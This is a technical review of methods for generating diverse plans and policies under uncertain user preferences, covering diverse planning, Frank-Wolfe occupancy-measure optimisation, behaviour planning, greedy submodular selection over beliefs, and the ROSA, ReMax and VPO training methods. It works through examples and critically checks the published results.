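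In tests on delivery problems, a planner that searched for plans one at a time, requiring each to be at least a distance d from the earlier ones, solved many more problems than one that searched for all k plans at once. A planner that only varied its search at random usually returned much more similar plans, and on the slowest problem it took about 100 minutes per plan instead of three to four.

### When it knows something

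Often the planner knows what the user cares about but not how much. A traveller may want a journey to be both short and cheap without being able to say what an hour is worth. Nguyen and colleagues give each plan the value

V(p, w) = w · time(p) + (1 − w) · cost(p),

where lower is better and the weight w is unknown. The planner has a probability density h(w) for it, which is a belief over objectives. The value of a set P is

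∫ h(w) min_{p ∈ P} V(p, w) dw,

which is the expected value of the plan that users choose if they know their own w and pick the best plan on offer. The measure comes from operations research, where it is called Integrated Convex Preference.

In their example there are seven plans, but only three are ever the best choice:

| Time | Cost | Best if w is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | below 2/3 |
| 7 | 15 | between 2/3 and 10/13 |
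| 4 | 25 | above 10/13 |

If all values of w are equally likely, the set of these three plans has a value of 7.32, and adding the other four doesn't improve it.

Drawing a few weights at random and finding the best plan for each ignores the plans already in the set. For example, a set with two plans, one with time 6 and cost 22 and the other with time 10 and cost 12, has a value of 10.43. If the planner draws w = 0.8, it adds the best plan for that weight, which has time 4 and cost 25. This lowers the value only to 10.05, because the set already contained a fast, expensive plan. Adding the slow, cheap plan would have lowered it to about 7.7.

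### Diverse stochastic planning

If actions can fail, the robot needs policies instead of fixed plans, and two runs of the same policy may differ. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* (Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares policies by how much time the robot spends in each state. In this setting, called diverse stochastic planning, the robot knows a reward function but not the user's further preferences. It computes k policies that all score well on the known reward but differ from one another, and the user chooses one.

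They describe a policy π by its occupancy measure, the long-run share of steps in which the agent is in state s and takes action a:

ρ(s, a) = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π).

These shares add up to 1. Apart from scale, they play the same role as the variables y(s, a) in Etessami and colleagues' linear programme and determine the policy in the same way. The average reward per step is Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in ρ. Describing a policy by these shares doesn't require knowing the particular task, and it covers both the states an agent visits and the actions it takes there.

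To measure how different two occupancy measures ρ and ρ′ are, Ghasemi and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With m = (ρ + ρ′)/2 as their average, it is

JSD(ρ, ρ′) = ½ Σ ρ log₂(ρ/m) + ½ Σ ρ′ log₂(ρ′/m),

where the sums run over all pairs of states and actions. It is 0 for identical measures and 1 for measures that never overlap. For example, if two vacuuming policies spend half of their time in the same corridor, doing the same things there, and the other half in different rooms, the divergence is 0.5.

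The objective adds the average reward of the k policies to their average divergence, with a weight λ:

f = (1/k) Σᵢ ⟨ρᵢ, r⟩ + λ · 2/(k(k − 1)) Σ_{i<j} JSD(ρᵢ, ρⱼ).

Here ⟨ρᵢ, r⟩ is the average reward of policy i, and k(k − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. At λ = 8, raising the average divergence by 0.1 is worth 0.8 units of reward per step.

To maximise f, they use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which replaces a difficult objective with a series of linear ones:

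1. Start with k random policies and compute their occupancy measures.
2. Compute the gradient of f, which shows how much f would change if a policy used each state and action slightly more.
3. Treat the gradient as a reward, and find the best occupancy measure for each policy with a linear programme.
4. Stop if the linear approximation promises almost no further gain.
5. Otherwise move all the policies towards these new measures, with a step size between 0 and 1 that a line search chooses, and return to step 2.

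The gradient has a simple meaning. Up to a constant factor, policy i receives the reward

r(s, a) + λ/(k − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} log₂[2ρᵢ(s, a) / (ρᵢ(s, a) + ρⱼ(s, a))].

The logarithm is positive where policy i goes more often than policy j and negative where it goes less often. Finding each policy is therefore an ordinary planning problem with a bonus for going where the other policies go less often.

The formulas also imply that f has a maximum at which every policy is deterministic. The reward is linear in ρᵢ and the divergence is convex in it, so if the other policies stay fixed, a mixture of two occupancy measures scores no higher than the weighted average of their scores. The better of the two therefore scores at least as high as the mixture.

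Convexity also means the algorithm can get stuck, since a convex function may have many local maxima. Ghasemi and colleagues prove only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where, judging by the gradient, no small change would be an improvement. Their proof also requires every ρᵢ(s, a) to stay above a small positive number, because the gradient has no limit near zero.

Singh, Saket and Raghuveer (2025), in *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning*, use the Frank-Wolfe method for a related problem in which no person chooses a plan. Their agent draws a policy from a mixture for each episode, and the goal is for the mixture to spread its visits evenly over many goal states. This objective is concave, so the method approaches the global optimum, up to estimation error.

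### Routes through a grid

Ghasemi and colleagues tested their method in grid worlds of 19 by 19 squares, divided into rooms with a door between neighbouring rooms. The agent starts in one corner room, collects a large reward at a goal in the opposite one, then returns to the start. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.95. In the four-room version, the agent gains 400 for reaching the goal, loses 200 for hitting a wall or an obstacle, and loses 4 for every other step.

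They compared Frank-Wolfe with projected gradient ascent, which follows the gradient of f and then moves the result back to the nearest feasible occupancy measure. With two policies and λ = 8, the averages over ten trials were:

| Algorithm | Reward per policy | Divergence | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank-Wolfe | 13.24 | 0.50 | 26.90 |
| Projected gradient ascent | −39.02 | 0.34 | 1,488.76 |

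An agent that never moves has an average reward of −4, so the policies from projected gradient ascent were much worse than doing nothing. Ghasemi and colleagues blame small errors in the projection. They stopped the projection solver after at most ten iterations, so a more careful implementation might have done better, but it would have been even slower.

In the nine-room version, there are six sensible combinations of doors between start and goal, so they asked for six policies. As λ rose, the policies became more diverse and the average reward fell only slightly, until it dropped sharply at around λ = 8. At that point, the set that scored highest on the objective in some trials included policies that never reach the goal.

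This happens because an ordinary step in the nine-room world lowers the reward by only 1.2. Six policies that stand still on six different squares never overlap, so their divergence is 1 and their total score is λ − 1.2. A set that reaches the goal, with average reward R and average divergence D, scores R + λD. Standing still therefore scores higher when λ(1 − D) is greater than R + 1.2. A designer could avoid this by setting a minimum reward for each policy and maximising only the divergence. The minimum is a linear constraint on ρ, so it would fit into the linear programmes.

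At λ = 8, one sample trial with six policies produced five clearly distinct routes and one near-copy. When Ghasemi and colleagues asked for four policies in the same world, all four were distinct. In another trial with six policies, two pairs went through the same doors, leaving four different routes. The average divergence fell as the set grew, because the building has a limited number of distinct routes.

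These experiments measured reward and divergence. They didn't include a user with a hidden preference, simulated or real, so they don't show that such a user would find a better policy in the set than the one with the highest known reward.

### Defining difference by meaning

A distance or divergence reduces all the differences between two plans to one number, so the user can't see from it how the plans differ. *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the designer list the features that matter. In its example, a team of rovers has to collect a soil sample, a rock sample and an image, and the designer cares about the order of collection and the number of rovers used. These two features form a grid. Plans in the same cell count as the same behaviour, and the diversity of a set of plans is the number of cells it covers.

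In a comparison of two sets of three plans, the set with an action-based diversity score of 0.81 covers two cells, while the set with a score of 0.55 covers three. The planner finds a plan, excludes that plan's cell, and searches the remaining cells for another until it has enough plans or no cells are left.

Abdelwahed and colleagues compared behaviour planning with FI, an existing planner that forbids individual plans and their reorderings. They asked for five plans of minimum length per task. On the 183 tasks that both planners solved, behaviour planning covered 812 cells and FI covered 653, even when they selected the five plans from FI's output that covered the most cells. But behaviour planning solved only 213 of 1,450 tasks, while FI solved 559.

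This version needs a formal description of every action. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the description with a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It defines each cell by LTL formulas. For goals g and h, for example, "g before h" is ¬h U g, the same form as the rule that the plate goes down before the bowl. The planner searches sequences of actions and abandons any that fall into a cell it has already covered.

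They tested it on 1,358 tasks, including levels of the puzzle game Puzznic and simulated attacks on computer networks. The baseline was a version of the planner that only avoids returning the same plan twice. For ten plans per task, the results were:

| | With cells | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 78 | 179 |
| Cells covered, on the 73 tasks that both solved | 537 | 195 |
| Average time in minutes | 8.17 | 0.40 |

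The planner covered about seven cells per task instead of fewer than three, but it took twenty times as long and solved fewer than half as many tasks. It is also designed to maximise the cell count, so it should do well by this measure. Whether users would value the extra cells depends on the features. One of the two general features is the exact cost of a plan, so two plans that achieve the goals in the same order count as different if one takes a single extra move.

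*From Stories to Cities to Games* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the planner in three domains. The planner generated three versions of the Aladdin story that differ in who marries whom, and two land-use plans for the town of St Andrews with different scores for sustainability and diversity. It also found two routes through part of a *Super Mario Land* level. Mario kills an enemy on one and avoids it on the other. The demonstrations show that designers can express quite different ideas of variety as features. The researchers didn't test whether writers, town planners or game designers found the sets of plans useful.

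### Different plans can satisfy the same formulas

If the robot has a belief over specifications, a set of plans can look diverse and still be a poor choice. In the request to set the table "in the usual order", the readings "plate first", "fork first" and "glass first" have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Add five more objects that none of the readings mentions, so that there are eight to place. Nguyen and colleagues' state-based distance then gives:

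| The robot offers two plans | Distance | Probability that one is right |
|---|---|---|
| One starts with the fork and ends with the glass, and the other is its exact reverse | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Both start with the plate and place the other seven objects in opposite orders | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| One starts with the plate and then the fork, the other swaps these two, and the rest is identical | 0.125 | 0.95 |

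The two plans that are furthest apart are the least useful pair in the table. The plans in the best pair differ only in their first two steps. Offering both plans that start with the plate is no better than offering one of them, because they satisfy the same reading and violate the same two.

Features chosen without regard to the belief can have the same fault. A designer could use the candidate formulas themselves as features, so that each cell stands for one combination of satisfied and violated formulas. The final states of Shah and colleagues' compiled automaton already record these combinations. But counting cells would ignore the probabilities, as maximum coverage does, and even a plan that violates every formula would still add to the count.

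The robot can use its belief to measure directly how likely a set of plans S is to contain one the person finds acceptable. If the belief is right, this probability equals F(S), the total probability of the formulas that at least one plan in S satisfies. F(S) has the same form as Nguyen and colleagues' measure for partly known preferences, with formulas in place of weights.

For the three readings, the best single plan has F = 0.80. The best pair, one plan that starts with the plate and one that starts with the fork, has F = 0.95. To be sure of offering this pair, the robot has to choose the two plans together, because two independent samples from one random policy may both start with the plate. The value of 0.95 also depends on the person looking at both plans and recognising the right one. If the person rejects both, the robot learns that the glass goes first, as it could have by asking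 a question.

A set of plans is worth offering only if the candidate specifications conflict. On the small table, laying the plate and then the bowl satisfies both φ₁ and φ₂, so a single plan already has F = 1.

### Choosing the set greedily

Finding the best set of k plans is hard in general because the number of possible sets grows quickly. A greedy planner starts with the plan that satisfies the specifications with the most total probability, then repeatedly adds the plan that covers the most remaining probability. For the three readings, it picks "plate first" and then "fork first", and these two plans are the best pair.

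The greedy choice isn't always optimal. Take four formulas with probabilities 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24, and three plans:

- Plan 1 satisfies φ₁ and φ₂, with a total probability of 0.50.
- Plan 2 satisfies φ₃ and φ₄, also 0.50.
- Plan 3 satisfies φ₁ and φ₃, with a total of 0.52.

The best pair is plans 1 and 2, which together satisfy all four formulas. A greedy planner begins with plan 3, and either of the others then adds only 0.24, for a total of 0.76.

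There is a limit to how bad this can get. Let F* be the value of the best set of k plans, and let Sᵢ be the greedy set after i plans. The best set satisfies formulas with total probability F*, so at least F* − F(Sᵢ) of this probability belongs to formulas that Sᵢ doesn't satisfy yet. Only k plans account for it, so at least one of them would add (F* − F(Sᵢ))/k or more. The greedy planner picks the plan that adds the most, and its next plan therefore adds at least this much. The remaining gap obeys

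F* − F(Sᵢ₊₁) ≤ (1 − 1/k) (F* − F(Sᵢ)).

The gap starts at F*, since an empty set satisfies nothing. After k plans it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ F*, which is always less than F*/e. The greedy set therefore achieves at least

F(Sₖ) ≥ (1 − 1/e) F* ≈ 0.63 F*.

The guarantee is better for small sets, at 75% of the optimum for two plans and about 70% for three. The example above nearly reaches the 75% bound.

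The proof also covers policies with uncertain results. If policy π satisfies φ with probability v(π, φ), and the person picks the best policy for the formula they have in mind, the value of the set becomes Σ P(φ) max_{π ∈ S} v(π, φ). Adding a policy to a set still never helps more than adding it to a subset of that set. The proof relies only on this property, which is called submodularity.

Ghasemi and colleagues note that greedy algorithms have such guarantees in submodular problems but not in general. Their own diversity measure, a sum of pairwise divergences, isn't submodular, because a new policy adds its divergence from every policy already in the set and so contributes more to a large set than to a small one.

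The greedy method also suits PUnS. To find the next plan, the robot sets to zero the weight of every formula that a plan in the set already satisfies, then plans again with the same automaton. It should score violations as 0 instead of −1, so that an empty table doesn't get the best score. A set of three plans takes three runs of the planner.

All of this relies on the belief. In the earlier example, where a person alternates between laying forks and spoons, the robot learns a belief in which no likely formula requires cutlery. A table without cutlery then has F close to 1, so the robot has almost no reason to offer anything else. A planner that uses "which cutlery is on the table" as a feature would offer a table with a fork, one with a spoon and one with neither, and the person could pick an acceptable one. If the robot can show more plans than it needs to cover the belief, it can use the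 extra ones to vary features like this.

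## Training one policy on a distribution of reward functions

The greedy planner takes its earlier plans into account when it adds another. A language model that answers the same question four times usually generates each answer without seeing the other three, so the answers differ only if the model's policy is random. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) propose ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), a method for training such a policy.

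The argument for ROSA is that diverse behaviour is the rational response to uncertainty about the reward. This depends on ROSA scoring several answers together. If it scored only a single answer, there would be no reason to randomise, because some fixed answer always does at least as well as a random one.

### Scoring a set under each reward function

For a given prompt, the policy π generates n answers Y₁, …, Yₙ independently. The objective is

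J(π) = E[max(R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ))],

where the expectation also runs over the reward function R, drawn from a distribution ρ. Suppose each reward function gives 1 to the executions that satisfy one candidate formula and 0 to all others. Then ρ is a belief over specifications, and J(π) is the probability that at least one of n independent samples is what the person wanted.

When a policy samples several plans, the maximum over plans must be taken under each reward function before averaging over reward functions. Suppose a robot is asked to set the table "in the usual order", where the plate goes first with probability 0.8, the fork with 0.15 and the glass with 0.05. It samples one plan that starts with the plate and one that starts with the fork. If it averages the reward functions first, the plans score 0.8 and 0.15, so the maximum is 0.8 and the fork plan adds nothing. If it takes the best plan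 under each reading and then averages, the pair scores 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95.

Scoring samples as a set doesn't favor varied answers if there is only one reward function. If a single answer is known to be right and the policy gives it with probability p, at least one of n samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is highest when the policy always gives that answer (p = 1). *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) makes the same point for tasks with many steps, where a deterministic policy remains optimal for one fixed value function however many tries the agent has.

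Language models are often trained with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which keeps the optimal policy random. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that, even with this penalty, scoring the best of k samples gives the same optimal policy as ordinary training on a transformed reward. In the transformed reward, differences near the top of the policy's usual range count up to k times as much, and differences near the bottom count for little.

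### Giving each sample its share of the credit

A policy gradient method changes the parameters θ of a neural network so that answers with more credit become more likely. If the m reward functions have probabilities α₁, …, αₘ, the credit for sample i is

Aᵢ = Σₖ αₖ [maxⱼ Rₖ(Yⱼ) − max_{j≠i} Rₖ(Yⱼ)],

and the parameters move in the direction Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇_θ log π_θ(Yᵢ). Credit is thus the amount by which the set's score would fall without that sample. If the robot samples the plate and the fork, the plate earns 0.8 and the fork 0.15. If it samples the plate twice, neither earns anything, because removing one leaves the other. The estimate is unbiased, which means that on average it equals the true gradient of J. It stays unbiased if the algorithm draws a few reward functions at random instead of going through them all.

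Because duplicate right answers earn no credit, learning slows down as the policy improves and more sets contain two right answers. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore also test ROSA+Softmax, which replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favours higher scores. A second right answer then still raises the score, but by less than the first. They prove that if the reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different single answer, any score with this property is maximised by a policy that spreads its answers evenly.

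### Equal and unequal beliefs

The maximum over n draws has the same optimum when the reward functions are equally likely. If there are m of them, each with a different right answer, the best policy for any n of at least 2 gives each answer with probability 1/m. For three equally likely readings of "the usual order", a single draw from this policy is right with probability 1/3, the same as a fixed choice. Two draws include the right answer with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, whereas repeating a fixed choice leaves the probability at 1/3.

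The number of samples affects training. With many more samples than reward functions, nearly every set of samples contains a right answer for each function, so the objective becomes almost flat around its optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues recommend fewer than 2m samples.

When the beliefs are unequal, the credit rule shows where the policy settles. A sample that is right under reading i earns credit αᵢ only if the other n − 1 samples all miss that reading. If the policy chooses the reading with probability pᵢ, the average credit is

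αᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

At the optimum this value is equal for every reading the policy uses, since otherwise shifting some probability to the reading with more credit would help. With two samples, the plate and the fork balance when 0.8 (1 − p₁) = 0.15 (1 − p₂), which gives p₁ = 0.842 and p₂ = 0.158. Both then earn 0.126. The glass could earn at most 0.05, so the policy never chooses it. If the policy uses k readings, the general solution is

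pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1)),

where the sum runs over the k most probable readings, and k is the largest number for which every pᵢ is positive. The paper doesn't work through an example like the dinner table, but its formula gives these values:

| Samples | Plate | Fork | Glass | At least one sample is right | A single draw is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
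| 2 | 0.842 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.697 |
| 3 | 0.698 | 0.302 | 0 | 0.877 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.337 | 0.043 | 0.912 | 0.549 |
| 8 | 0.468 | 0.324 | 0.209 | 0.981 | 0.433 |

According to the paper's abstract, ROSA obtains diversity "without sacrificing expected reward". This is true for equal beliefs but not in this example. The policy trained for two samples is right on a single draw with probability 0.697, about ten percentage points lower than a policy that always starts with the plate. But the probability that at least one of two samples is right rises by only 2.4 points.

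Even this small gain depends on how well the person choosing between the two samples recognises the right one. The samples differ 27% of the time, and if the person then picks at random, the result is no better than a single sample. To do better than always starting with the plate, the person has to recognise the right object in more than 91% of the cases where exactly one of the two is right. If the robot instead offers the coordinated pair, one plan starting with the plate and one with the fork, a recognition rate of about 84% is enough.

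When one answer satisfies every candidate, as on the small table, ROSA has no reason to produce variety at all.

### Entropy and diversity bonuses

Entropy bonuses and diversity bonuses are the usual ways to keep a policy diverse, and both modify a single reward function. A diversity bonus multiplies or adds to an answer's reward according to how much the answer differs from the other samples. GX-Chen and colleagues object that both bonuses can favour a worse policy because it is more varied, and that an entropy bonus also keeps the probability of every bad answer above zero.

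They illustrate this with three answers. A and B are right, and C is wrong. For ROSA, A and B each have their own reward function, and the two functions are equally likely. The definitions give the following scores, with an entropy weight of 1, a bonus that multiplies each reward by the share of other samples that differ, and four samples for ROSA:

| Policy | Share of answers that are A or B | Entropy bonus | Diversity bonus | ROSA |
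|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| A and C equally often | 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| A 20%, B 20%, C 60% | 0.4 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

With either bonus, a policy that is wrong half the time scores higher than one that is always right. ROSA ranks the two correctly. The diversity bonus does especially badly on repeated answers. If all four samples are A, it multiplies each reward by zero, so the set scores 0, whereas two As and two Cs score 4/3.

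A bonus based on a whole set can change which policy is optimal. If a large set's average reward is multiplied by the average difference between its members, a policy that chooses A and B equally often scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A policy that chooses A and B 40% of the time each and C, which earns no reward, 20% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512. Adding the bonus to the reward instead of multiplying avoids some of these distortions, but the designer then has to tune the bonus's weight. If the weight is too small, the policy may not become diverse, and if it is too large, the policy gives wrong answers.

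But the last row of the table contradicts the paper's claim that ROSA ranks imperfect policies correctly by their average reward. The policy in that row gives the wrong answer 60% of the time but scores 0.59, while one that always answers A scores 0.50. This happens because the maximum gives a set with one right answer and three wrong ones the same score as a set with four right ones. The ranking is correct for a user who wants either A or B, sees all four samples and recognises the right one, but it is backwards for a user who reads only one answer. ROSA+Softmax is less extreme, scoring the last policy at 0.33, against 0.50 for always answering A.

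The methods also require different information. An entropy bonus works with the ordinary reward, and a diversity bonus needs a measure of difference. ROSA needs a distribution of reward functions, so a designer who has only one would have to invent others to use it.

### Experiments with opposed rewards, answer lengths and unreliable judges

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a very small transformer on a task in which two reward functions cancel out. The network reads three integers and writes five more. The first function gives 1 if all five have the same parity as the last integer read, −1 if all five have the opposite parity, and 0 if they are mixed. The second function is the negative of the first. Their average is zero for every output, and ordinary policy gradient training learned nothing, with or without a diversity bonus. Networks trained with ROSA produced matching and opposite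 sequences about half of the time each, and produced both kinds when sampled repeatedly.

This helps only users who can choose among several samples. A user who takes one sample has an expected score of zero, the same as with any other policy, because half of the outputs score 1 and half score −1 whichever function is intended.

A more realistic test used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Four equally likely reward functions each gave 1 to correct answers in a different length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. The model generated eight answers per problem. After ordinary training, its answers were mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. After training with ROSA, they covered all four ranges, and the model solved about as many test problems as it did after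 ordinary training, for any given number of attempts. This agrees with the theory that varying the answers does not lower the expected reward when the reward functions are equally likely.

The long answers weren't necessarily more useful. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that longer answers can be more detailed and didactic. Their appendix shows two answers to the problem (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, one 196 characters long and the other 4,245. The long one repeats the same two lines of arithmetic several times and adds general remarks on the uses of complex numbers. The reward functions checked only correctness and length, so the policy could satisfy them by padding a correct answer.

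The test closest to a belief over specifications used a panel of eight judges for each problem. Each judge had a target answer and gave a score of 1 to a response that matched it. Depending on the setting, six, three or one of the eight targets were correct, and the model wasn't told which. GX-Chen and colleagues compared ROSA with ordinary training on the judges' average score and with two pessimistic methods, one using the lowest score from any judge and the other using the average minus the standard deviation. ROSA was the most robust to unreliable judges on MATH. Models trained with it also had a higher probability of getting at least one of k answers right on AIME 2025, a harder competition that they hadn't trained on.

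The proofs don't explain this result, at least not with six correct judges. If the two mistaken judges have different targets, the three possible answers have weights of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the average score clearly favours the correct one. With eight samples, the optimal ROSA policy would give the correct answer only 44% of the time and each wrong target 28% of the time. A model that had fully learned this policy would be much worse on a single attempt than one trained on the average score. A possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that wrong targets are hard to learn because they don't follow from the problem. The model would then never get near that optimum, and the set score would only keep it from settling on one kind of answer too early.

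Another experiment used six reward functions with weights from 0.1 to 0.3, each with a different best action in some situations. With a small entropy bonus, ordinary training converged on the actions favoured by the functions with the largest weights. With a large bonus, it also chose actions that none of the functions rewards. The policy trained with ROSA covered all six functions. The paper describes this policy's choices as proportional to the weights, but by the paper's formula they should be somewhat more even than that. For example, when all six best actions differ and the policy has eight samples, weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 lead to probabilities of about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.12.

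### ReMax: varied behaviour as a way to learn

Scoring the best of several tries under an uncertain reward predates ROSA. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) develops an objective called ReMax, which members of the group first proposed in a 2022 preprint. For a single choice, ReMax is identical to ROSA with the maximum. In the paper's example, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent believes with probability 0.75 that the second action is the rewarded one. With one try, the agent should always choose the second action. With two tries, by the formula above, it should choose that action 75% of the time, and with five tries about 57%.

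ReMax instead uses the randomness to help an agent find a good policy during training. An agent that will face the same situation again can benefit from trying an action that looks worse now. How much it explores depends on how uncertain the rewards are. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 2 and another gives 10 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1. With two tries, the best ReMax policy chooses the risky action about 31% of the time. If the risky action gives 3 with probability 1/3, the average is still 1, but the best policy chooses it only 20% of the time. A policy trained with an entropy bonus treats the two cases alike because it depends only on the average rewards.

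In a task with many steps, an agent usually can't return to an earlier state and try again, so ReMax replaces real retries with the agent's estimates of how much reward would follow each action. These estimates keep changing during training, and the version that Nishimori and colleagues tested treats each new set as a sample from a distribution instead of keeping an explicit belief about the reward.

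ReMax also allows a fractional number of tries, m. On MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, values of m between 1.2 and 1.4 worked best, and ReMax outperformed the same learning algorithm with an entropy bonus. The trained agents always took their most probable action in the MinAtar tests, so varied actions could help only during training. On Craftax, a larger game of survival and exploration, ReMax with m = 1.2 reached 11.87% of the maximum reward. This was about as good as the same algorithm with a tuned entropy bonus, which reached between 11.66% and 11.85%, and better than the 9.31% it reached without one. With m = 1.4, ReMax fell to 10.79%.

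### Vector Policy Optimization: several answers in one response

In May 2026, a month before ROSA appeared, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) published *Vector Policy Optimization*, or VPO. Their starting point is that many rewards have several components. A program may pass some tests and fail others, and each test can count as a component. VPO draws random weights w for the components and scores a set S of answers by

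R(S) = E_w[max_{y ∈ S} w · r(y)],

where r(y) is the list of component scores for answer y. This has the same form as the measure that Nguyen and colleagues used for travellers who hadn't said how much time and cost matter to them. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that it is also a special case of ROSA, in which each choice of weights defines a reward function.

However, the samples aren't independent, because the model writes three answers one after another in a single response. It can base each answer on the earlier ones and make it different, a form of coordination that ROSA's samples lack. The disadvantages of writing the answers together are that the model must be able to follow a fixed format, long sets take a long time to generate, and all three answers receive the same credit even if only one was good.

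Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues don't treat the random weights as a belief about what the user wants. They assume that the final weighting is known, and they vary the weights in training so that a later search has a richer pool of answers to choose from. They tested the method on questions that require several documents (MuSiQue), mazes with gold, diamonds and lava, chains of five linked puzzles (EUREQA), and calls to software tools (ToolRL). The scores below are for the best of 30 answers under the known weighting:

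| Training method | MuSiQue | Maze | EUREQA | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, fixed weights | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.236 | 0.925 |
| One answer, random weights | 0.728 | 0.432 | 0.237 | 0.907 |
| Best of several separate answers, fixed weights | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.954 |
| Three answers in one response, fixed weights | 0.633 | 0.436 | 0.267 | 0.905 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.593 | 0.279 | 0.952 |

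The second row is a practical check of the averaging identity. With one answer at a time, random weights gave almost the same results as fixed ones. Random weights helped only when combined with sets of answers. VPO did better on all four tasks than three answers scored under fixed weights.

The third row suggests that scoring sets is often useful even with one reward function. In the mazes it accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary training, and on ToolRL it did slightly better than VPO. In theory a single reward function leads to a single best answer, but a model in training may take a long time to reach it, and its answers can remain varied until then.

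These methods do not always improve on the untrained model. In the mazes, the best of 30 answers from the untrained model scored 0.714, against 0.593 for VPO. With only three answers, the untrained model did far worse, scoring 0.341 against VPO's 0.512. VPO's answers were more varied, with an average distance of 1.006 between the component scores of two answers, compared with 0.905 for the untrained model. On the other three tasks, the untrained model was much worse than VPO.

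VPO also does less well when there are few answers to choose from. With three answers instead of 30, another method beat it on every task. In a programming test, a model trained the ordinary way did better with a single attempt, but the VPO model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far, on 32 problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. The search kept finding new solutions over 200 rounds with the VPO model but soon stopped improving with the other.

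VPO needs reward components that rank answers differently. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used five ratings of general answer quality that nearly always rose and fell together, VPO did no better than ordinary training. Using linear weights also excludes some compromises. If two answers have component scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), a balanced answer scoring (0.49, 0.49) is not the best under any weights, so VPO's training gives no incentive to offer it, even though some users may prefer it to either of the others.

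### Where the approach applies

ROSA treats a complete response as one action, which suits a language model that answers a question in a single turn. A robot could in principle treat a whole table-setting order as one action too, but GX-Chen and colleagues didn't test tasks in which an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. Their proofs also assume that each reward function gives 1 to one answer and 0 to everything else. Two formulas in a belief often share acceptable executions, and the equation for unequal beliefs doesn't cover that case.

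The maximum also assumes that the rejected samples do no harm. If one of four draft emails is good, the user can delete the other three. If a robot samples four ways to cross a room and one leads over a wet floor, the objective counts only the best route for each reading, so training does not penalize the wet route. That route is harmless only if the robot shows the routes to someone before it moves. A policy trained for many samples is also a poor choice for acting directly. When trained for eight samples, the policy in the dinner-table example starts with the glass 21% of the time, although the belief gives this reading a probability of only 0.05.

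ROSA takes the distribution of reward functions as given. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the functions and chose their weights. A mistaken reward function gets a share of the samples like any other. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the results. A later version of the VPO paper explains how the two methods differ in sampling and assigning credit but doesn't compare their performance, so it is still unknown how much ROSA's coordinated answers improve performance on the same task.
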